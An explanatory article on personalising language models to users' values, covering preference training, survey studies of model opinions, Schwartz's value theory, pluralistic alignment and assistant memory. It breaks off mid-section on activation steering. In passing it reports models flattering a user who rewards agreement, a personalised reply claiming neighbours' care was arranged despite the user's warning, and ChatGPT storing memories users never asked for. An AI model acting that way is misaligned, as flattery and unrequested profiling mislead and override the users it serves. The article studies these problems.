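# Personalising language models to users' values, and how to tell whether it works

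## One default model for many kinds of user

Personalising a language model means changing its answers based on information about the person using it. This information might be a few lines typed into a settings page, a record of earlier conversations, or a set of ratings. Without it, a pensioner in Sofia and a student in Stockholm who type the same question get the same reply, apart from some randomness in the wording.

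Personalisation is often a matter of convenience, such as giving shorter answers or remembering a user's job title. Personalising a model to users' values is harder. A value is a lasting priority, such as security or independence, that guides a person's choices across many situations. A preference is a narrower thing, a choice between particular answers or a rating of them. It may reflect a value, but it may also reflect taste, mood, or the fact that one answer was better. Developers train assistants on preferences, so anyone who wants a model to reflect values has to start with them.

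Hundreds of millions of people use AI services with personalisation features, according to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). ITdaily's *Six out of ten Belgians used an AI chatbot in 2025* reports that 61% of Belgians used one that year. The figure comes from a poll that the research firm Ipsos ran for Google in 21 countries, with 1,000 adults in Belgium.

### How an assistant learns from people's choices

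Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. The result has knowledge and fluency but is not yet a good assistant. Much of the further training relies on people comparing answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained GPT-3 on sample answers written by contractors. The resulting model then produced between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, with each pair recording that one person put one answer above another.

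To learn from such pairs, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r, the reward, and links the scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, people should split evenly between them. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scored answer should win 73% of comparisons, and if they differ by 2, it should win 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

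A reward model is a second model that estimates these scores, including for answers that nobody has rated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build one. Developers take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs one number instead of text, and train it so that the differences between its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards answers that score highly. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because a reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble its training examples. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

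Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a separate reward model is unnecessary. For any given reward and penalty, the best possible assistant has a known mathematical form, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the assistant's own probabilities. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, each answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore train the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

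Both routes are forms of preference fine-tuning, and neither specifies whose preferences to use. InstructGPT used those of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom OpenAI had selected with a screening test. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To limit costs, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, which hid much of the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to these contractors, to the researchers who wrote the instructions and to OpenAI's early customers, not to human values at large. Annotation projects have grown since, but Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still describe "human preferences" as the judgements of annotators. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), the standard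 procedure still fits one reward model to everyone's pooled judgements.

### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose that 60% of users prefer a direct answer, A, and 40% prefer an answer with careful caveats, B. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses this split to argue against pooling preferences. To match the split, the reward model has to make σ(r(A) − r(B)) equal 0.6, so the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap is small, and at this stage the reward model still represents the split accurately.

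The problem arises during optimisation. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, training moves the odds of A over B to e^(0.41/β). The assistant then gives A 60% of the time with β at 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. Without the penalty, everyone gets A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, proved that the same happens with a 51 to 49 split, and they call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". The starting point matters too. With β at 1, an assistant that began by giving B 80% of the time would give A, the majority's favourite, only 27% of the time after training, even if the reward model had measured opinion perfectly.

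Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which makes the assistant's answers follow the measured split. This suits some purposes, such as their example of a restaurant chain that wants to know how many customers would like a vegan dish, but it does little for the individual user. If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, an assistant that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, regardless of who is asking, gives a user the preferred answer in 52% of cases on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Giving everyone A would satisfy 60%, and an assistant could do better only if it had some information about who prefers which.

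How much personalisation could help depends on how the 60% arises. Perhaps six users in ten always want directness and four in ten never do, or perhaps every user is close to indifferent and picks A six times out of ten. Both populations produce the same pooled data and the same gap of 0.41, but personalisation could help a great deal in the first and hardly at all in the second. To tell them apart, a developer needs repeated choices from the same identifiable people.

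DPO has the same problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one and has no theory of whose preferences count. In practice, though, pooling handles differences between users somewhat better than the example suggests. Kirk and colleagues observe that people with different preferences also tend to ask different questions, so a model trained on pooled choices can learn to answer different kinds of prompt in different ways. The problem in the example arises when two people ask the same thing and want different replies.

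### Whom the generic answer fits

Researchers have mostly tested how well a default model fits different users by giving models questions from opinion surveys and comparing their answers with those of real respondents. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared the spread of answers from nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models with that of 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the general population's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change.

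Training on human feedback seemed to make this worse. OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, matched very conservative and liberal Americans almost equally well, at 0.772 and 0.774. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored lower for both groups, at 0.661 and 0.721, with the larger drop for conservatives. Every model matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. Instructing a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly.

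In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They tested one Anthropic model, whose human feedback came mainly from North Americans. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Putting the questions in Russian did not bring the answers closer to Russian opinion. Asking how a Russian would reply shifted the answers, but sometimes produced a caricature. For example, the model then gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex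 between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a view that about 31% of Russians held.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a study from Ghent University, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 questions from the European Social Survey, twenty times each. (The ten include one Mistral model twice, at two levels of reasoning effort.) They kept the questions that every model answered and compared each model's most frequent answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. To score a question, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtracted the result from 1. A person's score is the average over all questions.

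Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst, with a difference of 0.0896. That is about one step on an eleven-point question, or a little under half a step on a five-point one, averaged over the whole questionnaire. Better educated and better-off people matched more closely. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who felt least comfortable. Muslims scored 0.035 below the average, the largest shortfall of any social group in the study. The gap between men and women was under 0.01. The gaps between countries barely changed when the researchers reweighted each country to have the same mix of education, income and other traits, so differences in social make-up do not account for them.

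Country and fifteen social traits together explained between 28% and 43% of the variation in how well a given model matched individual people. Some of the rest must be noise, since people answer surveys carelessly or change their minds. Still, a developer who knew a user's nationality, age, income and religion would be missing most of what determines the fit. For most of the models, country explained far less on the 21 questions that measure broad personal values rather than opinions on public issues.

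The absolute scores call for more caution. They ranged from 0.581 to 0.745 across models, a wider gap than the one between Sweden and Bulgaria, but Claude Opus 4.7, which scored highest, tended to choose the midpoint of the scale. A midpoint answer is never very far from anyone's, so a high score may partly result from noncommittal answers. Wightman and colleagues also asked all their questions in English, and they acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may differ from what a model writes in ordinary use.

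Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a study conducted ahead of Sweden's 2026 election. Researchers had six models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, and compared each text's stance with the positions of the Swedish parties. Five of the models usually landed near the middle and favoured no single party, while xAI's Grok departed from the others on migration, crime and gender. The tendency to take middle positions therefore isn't just a product of multiple-choice questions. But the middle of Swedish politics is still a political position, and it may not be the middle in other countries.

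A closer match to users' views is not always the right goal. Santurkar and colleagues offered their test as a probe and warned developers against simply maximising the score. For example, the Ghent questionnaire includes an item on whether natural processes or human activity cause climate change. Bringing a model's answer closer to that of a respondent who doubts the human cause would make it less consistent with the evidence.

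### Ratings tied to the people who gave them

Surveys of opinion on public questions do not show which answers people want from an assistant, and ordinary preference data usually omits who chose the answers. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, combines both kinds of data. It covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, with 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings linked to profiles of the raters.

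Participants first completed a survey in which they gave their demographic details, described their values, and wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. Then they talked to models, sometimes about any subject they liked and sometimes about their values or a controversial issue in their community. In the first turn, each participant rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which gave two new answers to rate at each turn. The study used 21 models, all instructed to keep their answers under 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings.

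This gives researchers several choices from each identifiable person, which the pooled 60 to 40 record does not. But the conversations averaged only 3.4 turns, so there is little evidence about any one person. Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through the online platform Prolific, with samples matched to the census in the United States and Britain and smaller studies in other countries. They acknowledge that the participants lean White, Western and English-speaking, so the dataset has some of the same skew that researchers use it to study.

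### Models as judges

Collecting ratings from people is slow and expensive, and each new model needs new ratings. Many researchers now replace the people with a model judge, a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. The practice spread after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that GPT-4's choices agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time on general tasks, about as often as people agreed with each other. The judge could also work through thousands of comparisons in the time a person needs for a few.

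Researchers soon used model judges for questions about values too. *MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drew on the user profiles in PRISM. GPT-4o wrote 24,020 questions to suit these profiles, each with one answer that fitted the user's stated preferences and one that went against them. The models under test then wrote their own answers, and a model judge marked each one as fitting the user or not. Members of the research team checked samples of the data, but the users rated none of these answers.

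Agreement of 80% on general tasks is weak support for this use, because much of it comes from comparisons where one answer is better by almost anyone's standards. Where users split 60 to 40, a judge that always picks the majority's answer will be wrong every time for the other 40%.

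## What it means to reflect a person's values

People use the word "personalised" for at least five kinds of adaptation. Marta, an invented user, is a nurse whose 84-year-old mother lives alone. Facts about Marta describe her circumstances, such as that she works nights and that her mother has fallen twice this year. Style is how she likes replies to be written, which is bluntly and without preamble. Opinions are her positions on particular questions, such as whether the state should pay for elderly care, which she thinks it should. Preferences show in her choices, such as picking a checklist over an essay when a model offered her both. Values are her lasting priorities, the highest of which is caring for the people close to her.

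A person's values can easily differ from what her taste in tone suggests. A developer who saw only Marta's ratings would notice that she marks down gentle, sympathetic replies, and might conclude that other people's feelings matter little to her. A model trained on that conclusion would use the tone she likes but give her advice that ignored her mother's feelings. A developer who knew only her values could make the opposite mistake and train a model to write warm paragraphs that she can't stand.

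Opinions are a poor guide to values too. Two people may both want the state to pay for elderly care, one because they value equality and the other because they value social order, and they may well disagree on the next question. Marta may have chosen the checklist only because she was reading on her phone during a break. And a new fact, such as a diagnosis of dementia, can change the best answer without changing her values.

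*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) argues that preferences tend to capture surface-level choices tied to a context, while values are a steadier target for developers because they explain why people choose as they do. But values are vague. "Caring for the people close to her" does not settle whether Marta's mother should move into a home. To use values, a developer needs a list of them and a way to measure how much a person prioritises each one.

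### Schwartz's theory of basic values

The list of values most used in research comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose 1992 theory named ten. He traced them to three requirements of human existence: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups.

In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided Schwartz's ten basic values into 19 narrower ones, because some of the originals mixed separate motives. Security, for example, combined concern for society's stability with concern for one's own safety. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for society's stability strongly predicted whether people expected immigration to do harm, while concern for their own safety did not.

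| Part of the circle | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence–caring and benevolence–dependability (both towards people close to oneself); universalism–concern (equality and justice for everyone); universalism–nature; universalism–tolerance |
| Openness to change | Self-direction–thought; self-direction–action; stimulation |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement; power–dominance (over people); power–resources (material and social) |
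| Between self-enhancement and conservation | Face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | Security–personal; security–societal; tradition; conformity–rules; conformity–interpersonal (not upsetting others) |
| Between conservation and self-transcendence | Humility |

The 19 values form a circle in this order, with the last row joining the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both. For example, a trip somewhere unfamiliar can satisfy stimulation and hedonism. Values become less compatible the further apart they are on the circle, and those on opposite sides usually conflict, as stimulation and security do. Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, where each shade runs into the next. The number 19 is therefore partly a matter of convenience, and researchers who need less detail merge neighbouring values into ten or four.

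The current questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, never mentions values. It consists of 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value, such as "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how similar the person described is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Because people tend to think it desirable to call values important, four of the six options express some degree of similarity. People also differ in how generously they rate everything, so researchers often subtract each person's own average:

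centred score = mean of the value's three items − mean of all 57 items

Suppose one person averages 5.2 across the questionnaire and 5.4 on personal security, while another averages 3.6 and 4.6. Their centred scores for security are 0.2 and 1.0. Security stands out more among the second person's priorities, although the first person rated it higher. The full set of 19 centred scores, called a value profile, describes how important each value is to a person relative to their other values. It cannot be used to tell whether one person cares more about security than another in absolute terms.

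The cross-cultural evidence for this scheme is fairly strong. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed 53,472 people's answers to a questionnaire with 32 language versions. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most. Across the groups taken together, the values fell in exactly the order the theory predicts.

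Comparing countries' average scores is harder to justify because the same score has to indicate the same strength of value everywhere. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not expect their data to meet that condition. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* raises the same problem for the 21-item version in the European Social Survey. Those items also separate only seven of the ten original values.

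Three items per value is also little to base one person's score on. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, internal reliability, which measures how consistently people answer the items for one value, ranged from 0.87 for universalism–nature to 0.59 for humility. Rival schemes exist, including one that sorts 18 rated values into six types. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that attempts to validate Schwartz's theory in China have given inconsistent results. And any fixed list may miss concepts that matter in a particular culture.

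### Three forms of pluralism

A value profile describes a person but does not specify what a model should do when people with different profiles ask the same question. Pluralistic alignment means designing models for people whose values differ, instead of for one average standard. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) gives three definitions of it that most later work uses.

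Overton pluralism takes its name from the "Overton window", a political scientist's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer to a question, either separately or combined in one reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to do this. Somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable, and including too many answers gives fringe views false balance. Showing how much support each answer has would help.

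A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes if, given a question and any attribute from the set, its response is consistent with that attribute or follows from it. The attributes may be values, schools of thought or groups of people. Kim and colleagues extend the definition to include how strongly a response should reflect an attribute, so that a user can ask for a slight or strong emphasis on tradition. The developer must decide which attributes to allow. Broad ones, such as nationality, make stereotyped responses more likely.

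A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population G if, for any question x, it gives each answer y as often as the people in G do, so that P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x). Researchers want this property when they use a model in place of survey respondents.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the distribution of answers to American survey questions. On one question, 53.8% called education spending a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% opposed it. The average distance between the model's distribution and the public's, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.13 on questions held back from training, compared with 0.22 across the whole dataset for the model before this training. Ordinary assistant training seems to have the opposite effect. According to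 *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a University of Washington thesis, it makes models harder to steer and worse at matching distributions.

None of the three definitions is complete until the developer says whose views count. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish between whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups, and show why matching views at one level is little evidence of matching them at the next. Suppose 80% of one group choose option A, and 20% of a second group of equal size do. A model that swaps these percentages still chooses A half the time overall, so it matches the whole population perfectly while misrepresenting both groups.

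The same reasoning applies to a subgroup and the people in it, so Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a related but separate problem and leave individuals out of their classification. A model can predict one user's choices well and still fail to cover the views of a population, or match a population without suiting any particular user.

Personalisation is closest to steerable pluralism, with the user's own profile as the attribute the model is steered to reflect. But a perspective such as "put equality first" is stated in full, whereas a model usually has to infer a user's values from incomplete evidence. Users also hold many values, some of which will conflict.

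### One question, four targets

Suppose Marta asks whether she should move her mother into a care home. An Overton-pluralistic answer would present the reasonable options: a care home, paid carers in her mother's own house, or the two of them living together. It would give the case for each and how widely people support it. It would not include leaving her mother alone without help, which falls outside the Overton window. Everyone who asked would get much the same answer.

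A steered answer would start from a stated perspective. If the instruction were to put the mother's freedom first, the reply would begin with what she wants and favour carers at home for as long as that could work. If the instruction were to put safety first, the reply would give more weight to the falls and probably favour the care home. The test is whether the reply follows the instruction, which is a separate question from whether it suits Marta.

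In the distributional form, if 45% of adults in Marta's country would choose carers at home, 35% a care home and 20% living together, the model would recommend the three options in roughly those proportions over a thousand conversations. That might help someone planning care services, but the recommendation Marta received would depend on chance.

An answer for Marta herself would draw on all five kinds of information. It would be short and blunt, and it would start from the falls and the night shifts, since these rule out any plan that relies on her being at home after dark. Suppose her profile puts benevolence–caring first, self-direction–action second and tradition near the bottom. The reply should then give weight to her wishes both to look after her mother and to keep running her own life, and it should not appeal to what families have always done. It should also include a question about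 what her mother wants, because the model has no profile of her mother, who will have to live with the result.

In this example, the facts determine much of the answer, and the values mostly affect how to weigh the options that remain. A daughter in the same position who put tradition first should hear the same account of the risk of another fall. The circle is again only a rough guide. Benevolence–caring and self-direction–action are about a third of the way round it from each other, so the theory does not class them as opposites, but they conflict in this decision.

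### How people judged a model's reading of their values

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested whether a model could work out people's values from ordinary conversation, and whether they recognised themselves in the result. Twenty participants, aged 23 on average, chatted with a bot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to behave like a curious friend, without mentioning values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages over about 24 days. They also completed the 57-item questionnaire, and a language model then completed it on their behalf, using only the chats.

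The model gave the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guessing on a six-point scale would give an exact match 17% of the time and come within one point a third to a half of the time. Always answering 5 would come within one point of every rating from 4 to 6, where ratings on this questionnaire tend to cluster. Yun and colleagues call the overall agreement moderate, with a rank correlation of about 0.58.

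The results for individual values show why a model's answers can be close to people's own and still mislead. On self-direction–thought, the model came within one point 74.6% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was 0.01, or practically nothing. Personalisation depends on telling people apart, which the model did not do for this value. Participants' own answers to the three items were also inconsistent with one another, so there may have been little for the model to detect. The model did better on achievement, where the corrected figure was 0.41, but badly on wealth. In one case, it cited a participant's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he did not care about being rich.

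Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the chart from their own questionnaire, and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised afterwards that she had misread some of the questions. Another said the model's readings had been better on the items he had found ambiguous.

In another test, a model answered five questions in each participant's place, including three that participants had written themselves. It wrote four versions of each answer, and participants rated how much each version sounded like them, from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"). The version based on their chats averaged 77%, and the version based on their questionnaire scores averaged 73%. A version with random values averaged 51%, partly because its answers were agreeable and general, and one designed to be the participant's opposite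 averaged 35%.

Style may partly explain the small gap between the top two. The chats showed the model how each person wrote, which 19 numbers cannot do, and the rating covered both an answer's content and its style. Some participants commented that they agreed with a position but would never put it that way.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values. This finding describes how the experience felt to a small group of mostly young people recruited through the researchers' own networks. Yun and colleagues distinguish it from whether the model had got anyone's values right.

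### Hard cases

A person's choices sometimes contradict their stated values. One participant rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 based on her chats. She found the difference fair because she did care about nature but wasn't doing much about it. People do describe themselves as they would like to be, but their behaviour is also an imperfect guide to their values because it depends on money, habit and the options available. If someone drives to work because there is no bus, we learn very little from that about how much nature matters to them.

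A chat log is an even weaker record because it contains only what came up. Another participant gave himself 5 out of 6 for the stability of society, but the model gave him 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. After reading the model's explanation, he began to think the lower score was right. But he also felt, perhaps rightly, that his chats had revealed a wish to be rich that he had talked himself out of admitting. When stated and revealed values conflict, the evidence often doesn't show which to follow, so a system would do better to show the user both and ask.

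Suppose a student values independent thinking and asks a model to find flaws in his arguments, but in the moment gives higher ratings to replies that agree with him. A model that learned from his ratings would come to flatter him, and one that steered towards his opinions would repeat them back to him. To act on his value, the model has to give him answers he may like less when he reads them, such as the best case for the other side. One participant in the study asked for something similar, warning that a mirror of oneself can become an echo chamber.

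Nationality is a poor guide to a person's values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three large datasets, the widest covering 67 countries, and found that countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, point out that individuals within each society vary a great deal. The Ghent study of commercial models is consistent with this. For most of the models, country explained much less about fit on value questions than on opinions.

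Some apparent national differences may also come from how people fill in forms. A Korean participant who preferred the model's chart to her own said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of the scale, and that she would answer more boldly a second time. She was generalising from her own experience, but such a habit could make country averages differ even if the underlying values were identical.

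Values can also change. In Schwartz's theory, they are relatively enduring, which makes them a more useful basis for personalisation than moods. But many of the participants were moving country or starting degrees and careers, and such transitions can shift priorities. One had chatted with Day during exams and another through a period of social anxiety. Yun and colleagues warn that a stored profile can make the effects of a bad month look like a permanent trait, and suggest that systems track how a person's values develop over time.

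A model's interpretation of a person's values can change that person's views. Several participants revised their view of a question, or of themselves, after reading why the model had answered as it did. A user's agreement with a profile they have already seen is therefore weak evidence that the profile was accurate before they saw it.

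## Personalising through what the model is told about the user

Deployed assistants mostly personalise by adding information about the user to the model's context, the text it receives along with a request, without changing the model itself. Two people who ask ChatGPT the same question can get different answers because the software adds different notes to each person's question. This is cheap because a developer can run one model for everyone, and users can correct a note without anyone retraining the model.

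Personalising this way takes four steps. The system collects information that the user states or that a model infers from what the user writes. It stores this information, often as short notes. When a request arrives, it selects the notes that seem relevant, and the model answers with those notes in its context. If Marta, the nurse with an elderly mother, mentions in March that she works nights, that fact could improve the advice she gets in June on care at home, but only if the system stored it and selects it for that request.

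### Where the information comes from

With custom instructions, users write the notes themselves. Marta could type once that she is a nurse and wants blunt answers, and the model would receive that in later conversations. She controls what the model receives, but few people would think to write down how they rank independence against security. Saved memories are notes the system makes from conversations, either automatically or when the user asks. Retrieval searches old chats for passages related to the current question and copies them into the context, so it can recover details that were never saved as notes.

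A demographic persona describes the groups a user belongs to, such as "a 45-year-old woman from Bulgaria", and the model must infer the rest. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) tested whether describing a group is enough. In one task, a model predicted the most common answer to survey questions in a given country. It was right 71.2% of the time when the prompt also contained example questions with the country's real answers. It was right 71.7% of the time when the example answers were instead inferred by a language model without human help and chosen to be consistent with one another. With the description alone, accuracy was about eight points lower. The knowledge was evidently already in the model, but the description alone did not bring it out. The task covered majority opinions, not those of individuals.

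Another approach is to train models to make better use of descriptions of the user. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, did this with over 1.3 million examples of personalised preferences and reported an average accuracy gain of 17% across four benchmarks.

### ChatGPT and Claude in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT combines several of these sources, including past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for personal context only when that is likely to improve a reply. It may list sources under the reply, but can omit some of what shaped it.

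OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024 and has since moved away from them. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process that draws on many conversations and keeps a summary of the user up to date. For example, after a trip, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the process produces a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel.

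Claude keeps notes by topic and adds to them during a conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each note. Paying users can also have it search their past chats, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, says that Claude does not store information about health, ethnicity, religious beliefs or politics unless the user turns this on. This default protects privacy but limits how well Claude can be personalised to users' values, since many people state their values most plainly when they talk about religion or politics.

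OpenAI's published tests of memory cover simpler things. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. OpenAI's examples of preferences include being vegetarian and wanting local suggestions. Checking whether a reply respects these is much easier than checking whether it gave enough weight to someone's independence.

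### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what saved memories contain. Eighty regular ChatGPT users requested copies of the data the company held on them, as European data protection law allows, and donated the copies to the study. These contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", and found them in 84 cases. The trigger words they list are English, while 48 of the 80 users lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. But a larger analysis had a similar result. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella had GPT-5 label 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of a request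 in 0.6% of them.

Neither result fits OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which defines saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) notes that the phrase "You're in control" appears five times in OpenAI's documentation on memory. Users can delete entries only after ChatGPT has written them, and they have to think to look for them.

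Dash and colleagues also found psychological insights in 52% of the entries. GPT-4o sorted the entries into seven kinds of mental state, and 73% of the psychological ones contained "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Beliefs, the category that includes values, appeared in 11% of the psychological entries, or less than 6% of all entries. Some psychological entries were revealing, such as one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions, but most recorded what the user wanted without the reasons for it.

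Most entries stayed close to what users had written. On average, 84% of an entry's words also appeared in the conversation or in earlier memories of the same user. In other entries, ChatGPT inferred a little more. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, it recorded that the user liked Nirvana. All these entries come from the older system. In the newer one, the background process writes the whole profile, and users influence it mainly by correcting it.

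### Choosing which values matter

A list of goals and preferences gives a model little basis for weighing one value against another. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, started with people's values instead. They took the profiles of 959 Americans who had completed the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire and selected 152 that differed from one another as much as possible. Each of the 19 values was the top priority for eight of the people selected.

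They then had language models write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle conflict. Each dilemma ends with an open request for advice, and other models checked that both sides were defensible. Real users occasionally ask such questions. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, a model classified 92 as seeking personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values.

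To personalise an answer, the system first has a language model give each value v a relevance score r_v for the dilemma: 0, 0.5 or 1. It multiplies this by u_v, the user's centred score for the value, which is negative for low priorities:

s_v = u_v × r_v

The system keeps the two values with the highest s_v, and the prompt instructs the model to give advice consistent with them. The prompt also lists up to two relevant values with negative user scores as lower priorities.

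In one of the study's dilemmas, someone has won a funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. Taking it would mean leaving a sister with newborn twins and three older neighbours who rely on this person for medication. The example user strongly prioritises achievement, self-direction and power–resources, moderately prioritises benevolence–dependability, and is about average on benevolence–caring. The numbers below are invented to fit that description.

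| Value | User's score u | Relevance r | s = u × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.3 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Self-direction–action | 1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Power–resources | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Benevolence–caring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Security–societal | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.40 |

The system selects achievement and self-direction, as it did in the study, and here it would name societal security as a lower priority. Power–resources is this user's highest value, but it is only partly relevant. The prompt leaves out dependability, even though the user cares about it and it is central to the dilemma.

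Without personalisation, the model advised staying at home, but every version given information about the person's values advised taking the residency. The reply based on the two selected values also said that arrangements seemed to be in place for the neighbours, although the person had warned that finding cover would be a scramble.

As written, the formula gives irrelevant values a score of zero, which ranks them above relevant values with negative scores. If a dilemma mostly involved things the user cared little about, the system could select a value with no bearing on the question.

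### Steering vectors and adapters

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tried two ways of influencing a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, beyond the prompt. Both start from about 137 pairs of answers per value. The two answers in each pair respond to the same dilemma, but only one strongly expresses the value.

Activation steering takes effect while the model is writing. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. The researchers ran the model on both answers in each pair and found the main direction in which the activations differed. This direction is the steering vector for that value. To express two values at once, the system adds both vectors to the activations in several middle layers at every step of the writing:

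h ← h + α(v₁ + v₂)

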